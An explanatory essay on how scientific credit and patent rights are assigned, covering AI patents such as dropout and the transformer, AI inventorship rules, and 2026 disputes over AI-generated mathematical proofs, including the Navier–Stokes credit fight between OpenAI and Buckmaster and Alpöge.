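Scientists credit whoever makes a discovery public first, whereas a patent goes to whoever files first at a patent office. Until March 2013, the United States instead gave it to the first person to invent. The application must explain the invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out, and the patent office normally publishes it 18 months after filing.

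The runner-up does much worse under patent law than in science. A scooped scientist still gets some of the citations, but an inventor who files second usually gets nothing. They may even have to stop using a method they worked out alone, because independent discovery is generally no defence to infringement.

A patent can also be transferred. Researchers usually sign their inventions over to their employer, which then owns the patent, but they are still named on it as the inventors. American and European law both exclude pure mathematics, so nobody can patent a theorem, but an AI method can qualify if the application presents it as a technical process or a working system.

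### When a preprint costs its authors a patent

To be patented, an invention must be new on the day of filing, meaning nobody has already made it public anywhere in the world. A preprint, talk, code repository or post on X can count as making it public, even if it is the inventor's own. American law makes an exception for inventors who file within a year of their own disclosure. European law has no such grace period and disregards a disclosure only if someone abused the inventor's confidence or the inventor showed the work at one of a few official exhibitions, and then only for six months.

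Suppose Priya posts a faster training method on arXiv on 10 January 2026. What she can patent depends on when she first files.

| Priya's first filing | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Still new | Still new |
| 1 September 2026 | Still new | Her own preprint bars it |
| 1 February 2027 | Her own preprint bars it | Her own preprint bars it |

If she files in the United States on 9 January, she has a year to file in Europe and keep the January date there. If she waits until September, she can still get an American patent, but she will have lost her European rights on the day she posted.

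Suppose Marco, who hasn't seen her preprint, files for the same method in March 2026. Her preprint prevents him from patenting it in either place. In the United States, it also prevents his application from blocking her September filing, because she published the method before he filed. Her scientific priority dates from 10 January in all these scenarios.

### Dropout and the transformer

Google's best-known AI patents show both sequences. Dropout is a way to stop a neural network from memorizing its training examples. For each example, the computer switches off a random half of the network's internal units, so that no unit can depend on particular others being active. After training, it switches all the units on and halves their outgoing weights, because about twice as many are now active.

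*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) made dropout public in July 2012, when all five authors were at the University of Toronto. The first patent application followed on 24 December, well within the American grace period, and the patent office granted *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016) on 2 August 2016. In Europe, the July preprint would have counted against any claim to the same idea. Google owns the patent, having bought in 2013 a start-up that Hinton founded with two co-authors, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.

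Google filed for a patent on the transformer before the scientific paper appeared. *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023), the European Patent Office's record of the related filings around the world, dates the first filing to 23 May 2017 and the paper to 12 June. Filing 20 days before the paper preserved Google's European rights, and the office published the granted patent in December 2022. Google filed again in August 2017, but anything that first appeared in that filing would have had to be new compared with the June paper.

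A patent applicant can write new claims years later and keep the original date, provided that the original application already described what they cover, whereas an arXiv author's later additions get only a later date. In February 2022 Google added claims to a Canadian application on generating a sequence one piece at a time, with self-attention over the pieces already produced, which is how chatbots write. The resulting patent names Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues as inventors and relies on the 2017 filings for its date (*Patent 3144674 Summary*, 2023). Google also has a separate American patent, granted in January 2023, on transformers that have only the text-generating half of the original design, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time*.

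Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over dropout or the transformer, although its competitors have built their main products on the transformer.

### What AI companies do with their patents

*Who owns AI* (2020), a working paper on companies' strategies, explains why a firm might patent a method and then give it away. A company with many patents can threaten to countersue if a rival sues it. Sharing the method also has benefits, such as attracting researchers who want to publish.

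AI companies have more often faced suits from small patent owners, who have little to fear from a countersuit if they sell nothing. Singular Computing sued Google in December 2019 over the chips Google uses for AI. Patsnap's *Singular Computing v. Google* records that both sides agreed to drop the case in March 2024 without a verdict. A database at Stanford Law School lists a 2025 patent suit against OpenAI in Delaware.

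Some companies publicly promise to limit how they use their patents. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges to use its patents only "defensively", as long as the other party doesn't make or support a legal claim against it or "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB objects in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that these exceptions are very broad. The objection is reasonable, since a competitor that takes OpenAI's customers arguably harms it. Courts have also said little about what such pledges are worth. According to *OpenAI's patent pledge*, a legal analysis, the first court to interpret one was the UK High Court, in a dispute between Moderna and the makers of a rival Covid vaccine.

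An inventor who only wants to keep a method free for anyone to use can publish it, which stops anyone else from patenting it later. Technical Disclosure Commons is a website for this purpose. Ding and Soricut (2019) used it to publish *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention*, which describes a transformer that attends only to nearby words. The text reads like a patent application, but its licence lets anyone reuse it.

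The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, counts patents by "family", the set of filings for one invention in different countries. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports more than 435,000 AI patent families published in 2025. Of these, 37,808 concerned generative AI, twice as many as in 2024. For scale, patent offices worldwide received 3.9 million applications on all subjects in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

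These counts are a poor guide to who is making discoveries. The largest owner of generative AI families is SoftBank, a Japanese investment and telecoms company, with 2,985. It filed virtually all of them in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has 1,083, while OpenAI had only 35 filings by late 2025. And only about 9% of the generative AI families published in 2025 had appeared in more than one jurisdiction, which suggests that most applicants didn't think theirs worth the cost of filing abroad. (Some will still do so later.)

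### Whether patents delay publication or force disclosure

Inventors who want European patents have to keep their inventions secret until they file. In 1997 the health-policy researcher David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of about 2,000 life scientists at American universities. Roughly a fifth said they had delayed publishing a result by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Patenting was a common reason, but others delayed to protect their lead over rivals or to slow the spread of unwelcome results.

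Delay doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers. Pierre Azoulay, Waverly Ding and Toby Stuart followed the careers of 3,862 academic life scientists and found in 2009 that patenting slightly increased the number of papers a scientist published. The researchers adjusted for productive scientists being more likely to patent, although no such adjustment is perfect.

Filing a patent application in AI need not take long. An American applicant can secure a filing date with a provisional application, which needs a full description but no formal claims, so a finished draft of the paper supplies most of what is required. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, was posted less than three weeks after its patent filing, and the dropout paper was posted without waiting for one. These two famous cases may not be typical, but they show that a company can patent a major method without holding up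 the paper.

The better argument for patents is that they lead companies to disclose methods they would otherwise hide. A change in American law provides some evidence. Applications filed before late November 2000 stayed secret until the patent office granted them, while those filed afterwards generally became public at 18 months. Deepak Hegde, Kyle Herkenhoff and Chenqi Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since the change didn't affect the European ones. They reported in 2023 that, after the change, the American patents were cited more often and sooner by later patents. Inventors also seemed to duplicate each other's work less.

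That study shows that earlier disclosure helps, but not that the inventors would have kept their work secret without patents. The economic historian Petra Moser studied that question using exhibits from nineteenth-century world's fairs. Chemical inventors rarely patented until advances in chemistry, including the periodic table, made it easier for rivals to analyse their products. They then turned to patents, apparently because secrecy had stopped working. If AI companies behave the same way, they will patent what competitors could work out anyway and keep secret the training methods that outsiders can't inspect.

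OpenAI's filings fit this pattern. WIPO describes them as covering product features such as text editing and image generation, not basic model designs, and infers that the company still relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) argues that OpenAI's reputation for avoiding patents is out of date, since eleven of its patents and applications had been published that year and it was paying for fast examination. Both accounts can be right, because filing more patents on products doesn't oblige a company to reveal how it trains its models.

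Patent publication is also slow by the standards of AI research. Google's transformer application became public on 29 November 2018, more than 17 months after the paper. By then OpenAI had released its first GPT model and Google had released BERT, both built on the paper.

### The HIV blood test

The dispute over the patent for the HIV test became a dispute over who had discovered the virus. In May 1983, Luc Montagnier, Françoise Barré-Sinoussi and their colleagues at the Pasteur Institute in Paris reported a new virus in a patient with early signs of AIDS. That December, the institute applied for a US patent on a blood test. In April 1984, Robert Gallo's group at the US National Cancer Institute announced that it had found the cause of AIDS, and the US government applied for a patent on its own test the same day.

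The American patent office granted Gallo's patent in May 1985, while the earlier French application was still pending. The Pasteur Institute had sent Gallo samples of its virus for research, and in December it sued the US government for a share of the royalties. The case also depended on whether Gallo's group had used the French virus to make its test, which meant settling what each group had discovered.

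The American and French governments ended the lawsuit in March 1987, when President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac announced that the two sides would share the patent rights and give most of the royalties to a foundation for AIDS research. Gallo and Montagnier also agreed on an official chronology of the discovery, which *Nature* published.

The dispute over credit continued after the agreement divided the money. Genetic comparisons later showed that Gallo's group had used the French virus, which Gallo accepted in 1991. The French sample had most likely contaminated his cultures. In 1994 the US government acknowledged that its scientists had used the French virus and gave the Pasteur Institute a larger share of the royalties. The 2008 Nobel Prize for discovering HIV went to Barré-Sinoussi and Montagnier, not Gallo.

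Gallo's group had nevertheless done essential work, growing the virus in the quantities a test required and producing much of the evidence that it caused AIDS. A contract can recognise both contributions by splitting royalties, but the prize committee was deciding who had discovered the virus, and it could not be bound by a settlement between governments.

### Who counts as an inventor

American courts decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's current instructions to its examiners, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), quote the standard definition of conception: a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The inventor needs to have a particular solution in mind, not just a goal or research plan.

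Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether a machine could legally be an inventor. He filed patent applications for a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases held that only a human being can be an inventor under American law. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about British law in December 2023, and added that owning DABUS didn't entitle Thaler to patents on its output. The British judges noted that the result might have been different if Thaler had said he invented the products using DABUS as a tool, but he had insisted that he was not the inventor. India and the European Union also require human inventors, according to *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026).

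In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to judge whether a human had contributed enough to an AI-assisted invention by applying a test designed for human co-inventors, which asks, among other things, whether each person made a significant contribution. It withdrew that approach on 28 November 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person, so someone who works alone with one has no co-inventor. The office now tells examiners to treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and to ask only whether the person conceived the invention. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, point out that both sets of instructions rest on the same court decisions. They think the office has shifted its emphasis towards granting patents without changing the law.

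Inventorship is hardest to decide when the idea comes from the AI tool. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and it gives her a structure that works. She understands the structure once she has read it, but she supplied only the goal, so it is doubtful that she conceived the molecule. Under the guidance, AI systems can "generate ideas" and the human user is still the inventor if she conceived the invention, but whether the chemist did so is the point in question. Her case would be stronger if she had specified much of the structure herself or had changed the model's suggestion in an important way.

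Examiners will seldom raise the problem, because the USPTO presumes that an application names the right inventors, but a competitor accused of infringement has a strong reason to raise it. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, relays a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that the USPTO's guidance doesn't bind courts and that judges haven't yet ruled on its approach. The firm thinks that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent, and advises inventors to keep their prompts as evidence. Many patents could be open to this challenge. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), wrote in *How the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office can help America* that AI had helped create 17% of the company's inventions in the previous year.

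Authorship of a paper is much less strictly defined than inventorship. A student who ran every experiment on somebody else's idea will usually be an author but not an inventor, and so will a supervisor who suggested only the goal. Ruslan Salakhutdinov is one of five authors on the dropout paper but is not among the four inventors on the patent. This doesn't show that he did less of the research, because a patent names only those who conceived what its claims cover. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) has eight authors, all of whom are also inventors on the American patent, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020), although the order of names differs. Order can matter a great deal to a researcher's credit for a paper, but it has no legal effect on a patent.

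Most journals and conferences also refuse to list AI systems as authors, but their reason is that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. The chemist can do that if she checks the molecule and explains how she got it, so she could publish the result under her own name and still be unable to patent it.

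## Who gets credit when an AI system makes the discovery

Anyone deciding how much credit the chemist deserves for her molecule would want to know what she asked the model, what it produced and what data it was trained on. This record of where the ideas came from is the result's provenance.

In mathematics, it is now often harder to establish where a proof came from than whether it is correct. The proof checker Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but a file it accepts does not record how anyone arrived at the proof. If one team copied another's proof line by line, Lean would accept both. The mathematician Olga Holtz wrote in a September 2026 post that checking a proof in Lean "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *No. 025*).

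A mathematician can say which papers she read and whom she talked to, and colleagues can check some of her account. For an AI result, much of the evidence of what it drew on is in prompts, logs and training data, which the company that built the model usually keeps private.

### Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one of its seven million-dollar Millennium Prizes for an answer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, while proving C or D would show that it can break down, possibly with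 a smooth external force pushing the fluid. Setting the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, to zero gives the Euler equations, which researchers often study alongside Navier–Stokes.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the successful approach to the 2021 doctoral thesis of Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most people in the field were using computers to look for a blow-up, as Thomas Hou and Guo Luo had done in 2013 for a fluid inside a cylinder. Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, worked without computers. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a single solution that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations.

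Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough. Smooth ripples can add up to something rough in the same way if they all start from the same point and each is half as tall and half as long as the last. Their total height never exceeds twice that of the first ripple, but each one adds the same slope at the starting point, so the slope there grows without limit as more are added. The prize requires a smooth force, and nobody had yet found a way to get one.

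### What each side proved

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about a year on this programme, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. Neither employer officially backed the collaboration, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Buckmaster says they obtained a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth force on 15 August 2026 and verified it in Lean on 22 August. He called the first AI-generated proof "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the pair started rewriting it to make it readable.

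In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI describes how its agents proved that the Euler equations can blow up with no force, and then that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with a smooth force, which establishes statements C and D.

| Equations that blow up | External force | Who proved it | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 7 September, just before midnight |
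| Euler | None | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Buckmaster and Alpöge (awaiting an independent check) | 20 November |

The two sides proved different theorems, so neither strictly scooped the other. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force and claims priority for the Navier–Stokes equations with a force.

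Mathematicians disagree about how much the force matters. According to Scientific American, OpenAI solved the Clay problem as written, but many experts had imagined the problem without a force and may see the solution as a loophole. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the forced version less interesting and says that mathematicians expected it to be much easier. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof removes the force and comes with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. But Liu wrote that month that nobody had independently checked the proof and that the pair had not released its numerical part. If the proof is correct, anyone who thinks only the unforced version counts should credit them with solving Navier–Stokes.

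### From the rumour to the releases

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had resolved two Millennium Prize problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open problems. For Navier–Stokes, they gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. Nearly 100 agents disproved smoothness for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean proof took another 17 hours.

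Buckmaster had heard that OpenAI knew of the pair's progress. On 3 September he wrote to a mathematician there, saying that the pair would post their work shortly. OpenAI asked for details and offered computing resources.

On 6 September Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, texted Alpöge. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he mentioned a Navier–Stokes proof produced "with very little human input" and promised the pair all the academic accolades. OpenAI says it believed at that point that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster spoke with OpenAI's researchers twice that afternoon, without Alpöge.

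Buckmaster and Bubeck give different accounts of these calls. Buckmaster says he declined two offers from OpenAI. Under the first, he and his collaborator would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. Under the second, Buckmaster would write up the Navier–Stokes result alone and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found it. He alleges that Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". He also says that when he threatened to go public, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career, which Buckmaster took as a threat.

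Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and that he said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a rival's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He apologized for the career remark. He says he made it after Buckmaster threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he retracted it on the spot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Bubeck and his colleagues had acted with integrity and generosity. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account.

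If Bubeck's account is right, Alpöge would not have lost credit for anything he had proved. The offer was still strange, because it would have made Buckmaster lead author of a proof that he had not found and, by his account, had not seen. A company can't decide who proved a theorem by promising somebody the accolades, much as the two governments in the HIV dispute could divide the royalties but couldn't decide who had discovered the virus.

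Buckmaster and Alpöge posted three papers on the night of 7 September, sooner than they had intended. OpenAI published its proof the next morning.

### Whether OpenAI's proof was independent

Nobody disputes that a rumour about the pair started OpenAI's effort. A rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem can help others solve it by suggesting that a solution is possible, just as Bell Laboratories' rivals could perhaps have built a transistor if they had known it could be done. OpenAI executives put the cost of their solution in the millions of dollars (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). Spending that much is easier to justify if the problem looks solvable.

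It is less clear whether OpenAI's proof drew on the pair's mathematics. Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing the prize with a smooth force, so he was suspicious when he heard that OpenAI had used one. But statements C and D have allowed a force since 2000, and OpenAI says it tried every version. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Quanta Magazine reports that both sides relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work.

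According to Scientific American, Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's remark unless Altman meant the Euler proofs. Two teams extending the same published programme would probably produce similar proofs, so the similarity is weak evidence of copying.

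The pair had also put all their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had accessed those sessions or been trained on them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It said it could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

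A day later OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* gives the full statement. The two months began about 9 July, so they include the breakthrough of 15 August but not most of the year's earlier work. According to The Pioneer, OpenAI has not published the materials behind its investigation or the agents' full logs.

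Buckmaster wrote in his first statement that he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data and was "not accusing anyone of anything". According to 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese news report, he later went further, saying that there is no evidence OpenAI used the drafts, but that the method of its proof and the timing strongly suggest it did.

The rumour, the published programme and an enormous amount of computing are enough to explain OpenAI's proof without the drafts, but the drafts may still have played a part. TNW says it would help to settle the question to know which products and plans the pair used and whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and to see the agents' logs. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Liu's notes from November still describe credit for the result as disputed.

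Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have the clearest claim to the approach. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. OpenAI's announcement, as first published, named neither of them. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to do it themselves, but he was very happy for Buckmaster.

### Two proofs from the same model

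In July 2026, two groups of cryptographers submitted papers with the same result to arXiv three hours apart. Nobody has accused either group of copying. Hall describes how it happened in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

The result concerns unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. It aims to encrypt a message so that an eavesdropper can't split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is known. Earlier schemes were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, had tried and failed to remove these limitations a couple of years before. In July, he and Amit Sahai of UCLA heard a speaker raise the problem at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

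Both then took it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that runs several agents in parallel. Ragavan ran the system for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used a system built at UCLA that helps models propose and criticize solutions. Each paper credits the model with the core ideas. Ragavan sent his proof to a friend, a student of Ananth's who had just heard about the other proof in a meeting.

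Discoveries are usually called independent when the authors worked separately, as they did here. That definition is based on the assumption that people who work separately also come up with their ideas separately, but in this case the same model supplied the main ideas to both.

As researchers turn to the same AI models, near-simultaneous results should become more common even if nobody copies anybody, so they'll be weaker evidence of copying than they used to be. Ananth says researchers who hear of an open problem now check first whether GPT can solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams working by themselves each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem. Both will succeed about 1% of the time. If both instead give the problem to one model that has a 10% chance of solving it, and the model succeeds either for both teams or for neither, both will succeed about 10%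 of the time.

It seems fair to credit both papers equally for the result, but neither deserves as much credit for the ideas as it would if its authors had thought of them themselves. The authors' clear contributions were choosing the problem, steering the model and making sure the proof was right.

### Two companies on the same day

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis the running time of any method must still grow exponentially with *n*.

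Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, says an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. If so, Anthropic had the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's announcement, but under the priority rule the two companies tied. An internal date counts for about as much as Newton's unpublished treatise, because even if the date is accurate, outsiders have to trust the company's records.

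These results are more plausibly independent than the encryption papers because they came from different models, although the models had learned from much of the same published research. One company's release might also have prompted the other's, which would explain the shared date but not how either model found its algorithm.

Two earlier results were announced further apart. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Days later, Liu reports, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. OpenAI's disproof was already public by then, so confirming that Claude's was independent would require checking what Claude had been able to read.

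### Thom and Kun's complaint

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released proofs of ten results by its model Astra. One showed that some groups are not "sofic", answering a question mathematicians had long asked. (A group is an algebraic structure, such as the set of rotations of a cube, and a sofic group is one that simpler groups can approximate in a particular way.)

OpenAI said in its press release that no one had made progress on the ten problems for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in Astra's proof combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their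 best in the paper itself to attribute the ideas, and blamed the company's publicity.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made a harsher charge about another of the ten results, on how densely balls can be packed in very high dimensions. He said the proof used an argument from a 2016 paper he had co-written as if it were new, and he called this research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper, and it also corrected the press release.

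In September Thom and Gábor Kun raised a different complaint. Torres passes on a report that they believe Astra's proof drew on their ChatGPT conversations about the problem. Readers can test Miller's charge by comparing two papers, but they can't test this one because the conversations and the training data are private.

As with Navier–Stokes, published work is another possible explanation, since Thom's own 2019 paper contained one of the main ideas. The complaint would be much stronger if Astra's proof contained something distinctive that otherwise appeared only in the chats, such as an unusual lemma or a mistake, but the report doesn't mention anything like that.

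### Whose name goes on the result

Researchers and companies have not agreed on whom to name as author when an AI system makes a discovery. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, selected from attempts at about 4,000 problems, with "OpenAI" as the only author. Liu says that about half were unverified on release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

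Alpöge puts his own name on work he does with Claude. In August he posted a 108-page manuscript on a question about six-dimensional spheres that Heinz Hopf asked in 1947, and in November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Liu describes the August manuscript as the product of an internal version of Claude under Alpöge's direction. The two encryption papers also carry their authors' own names, but the authors said that the model had found the main ideas.

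Listing a company as the author avoids giving a person credit for a machine's idea. A company can also promise to correct mistakes, as OpenAI has done. But readers can't tell from a company's name who chose the problem, who has read the proof, or who is responsible for looking up earlier work. If a person is listed, readers have somebody to ask, but they may overestimate how much of the thinking that person did. Legal rules on inventorship don't help, since nobody can patent a theorem.

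Disclosing who did what is more useful than either. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of quantum fields, states that its authors began work in April 2025 and had their main ideas by February 2026, before the most recent AI breakthroughs. It lists three talks from that spring at which they presented those ideas, which gives other people a way to check the dates. It also names the seven lemmas and propositions for which they used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers still have to trust the authors about the prompts, but they know which parts of the proof the models supplied.

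Outside review can also catch missing credit, if reviewers look for it. On 26 October OpenAI released a Lean-checked proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the next month, but their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. Lean could not have found that omission, and few AI results are reviewed by a committee of experts who could.

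Reviewing is also work, and reviewers may get no credit for it. In an open letter described by 华尔街见闻, mathematicians at Caltech complained that AI companies announce solutions and leave others to verify and repair them without pay or acknowledgement. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech on 10 September. Some reviewers publish under their own names. For example, nine mathematicians wrote a paper checking and explaining OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture.

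### The medallists' declaration

Twenty-five Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, published a declaration on mathematics and AI on 11 September. *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives extracts. The medallists accepted that AI could speed up real mathematical understanding, but they called the companies' approach "severely misaligned" with the aims of mathematics. They complained that companies often announce solutions in haste, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite other people's work. They also argued that an AI system's idea would never fully come to life without mathematicians willing to develop it.

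The August results and the Yang–Mills proof support the complaint about citations. In both cases, other people pointed out the missing credit after OpenAI published. The medallists are also right that a correct proof is of limited use to other mathematicians if nobody understands it.

The haste extends beyond companies. Buckmaster described one of his and Alpöge's papers as "AI slop" and apologized for it, blaming outside pressure. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper. Mathematicians have sometimes understood AI results quickly. After Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, other people verified it by computer within a day and Tao wrote an explanation.

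Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the Navier–Stokes result was symbolically "a big moment", though he hadn't yet read the paper. His view is compatible with the declaration, which objects to how companies release such results, not to the results themselves. In response to the criticism, Dan Roberts of OpenAI said the company recognized how disruptive AI's rapid progress could be and wanted more exchange with mathematicians.

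The medallists followed an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration called for disclosure, proper attribution, independent review and human responsibility for results. A company could meet most of these requests by delaying an announcement for a few weeks while specialists read the proof. But it would risk losing priority if a rival had the same theorem, as happened with OpenAI and Anthropic in October.

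### Whether researchers keep drafts out of AI tools

A mathematician who fears that her drafts will help a rival could stop showing them to AI systems. Сизов reports that after the Navier–Stokes dispute, mathematicians began to wonder whether their own Codex sessions had gone into OpenAI's newer models. But nobody seems to have measured how many have stopped sharing their drafts.

Many researchers still appear to use commercial AI models. The Yang–Mills–Higgs paper disclosed in November that two OpenAI models were used in the final stages of the work. In notes from the same month, Liu teaches mathematicians to use research agents that run on commercial models, but also warns that AI systems may train on anything a mathematician posts. The tools are now so useful that a researcher could lose a race by giving them up.

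Researchers can reduce the risk of a company training on their drafts without giving up its AI tools. According to Mills, OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what enterprise customers type, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Many researchers may not know which terms apply to them. Even in Buckmaster's case, Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* could not establish whether he had used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual, which may determine whether OpenAI was allowed to train on his drafts.

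## Whether credit incentives cause a flood of papers

The AI tools that researchers are reluctant to give up also make papers quicker to write. A common argument is that this has flooded the literature, because scientists earn credit by publishing and so publish more than anyone can use.

### How many papers are too many

A field is flooded when it receives more papers than its readers, reviewers and moderators can assess. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a repository's moderators can check 1,000 papers a week. If 990 arrive each week, they keep up. If submissions rise by about 6%, to 1,050, the backlog grows by 50 a week, and after a year each new paper waits behind 2,600 others.

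arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the repository's own announcement. Submissions therefore grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then by about 40% a year for two. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, or more than one for every five papers.

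Growth was fastest in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence. 闻乐 (2026), a Chinese technology journalist, reports that its submissions grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while other categories roughly doubled. (Some news reports say all of computer science grew sixfold. That can't be right, because computer science already made up over a third of arXiv's submissions in 2024, so the total would have more than doubled.)

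The conferences have grown quickly too. At their 2025 deadlines, NeurIPS received about 21,600 submissions, ICML about 12,100 and ICLR about 19,500. Two years earlier, ICLR had received 7,243, and referees wrote 28,000 reports to assess them.

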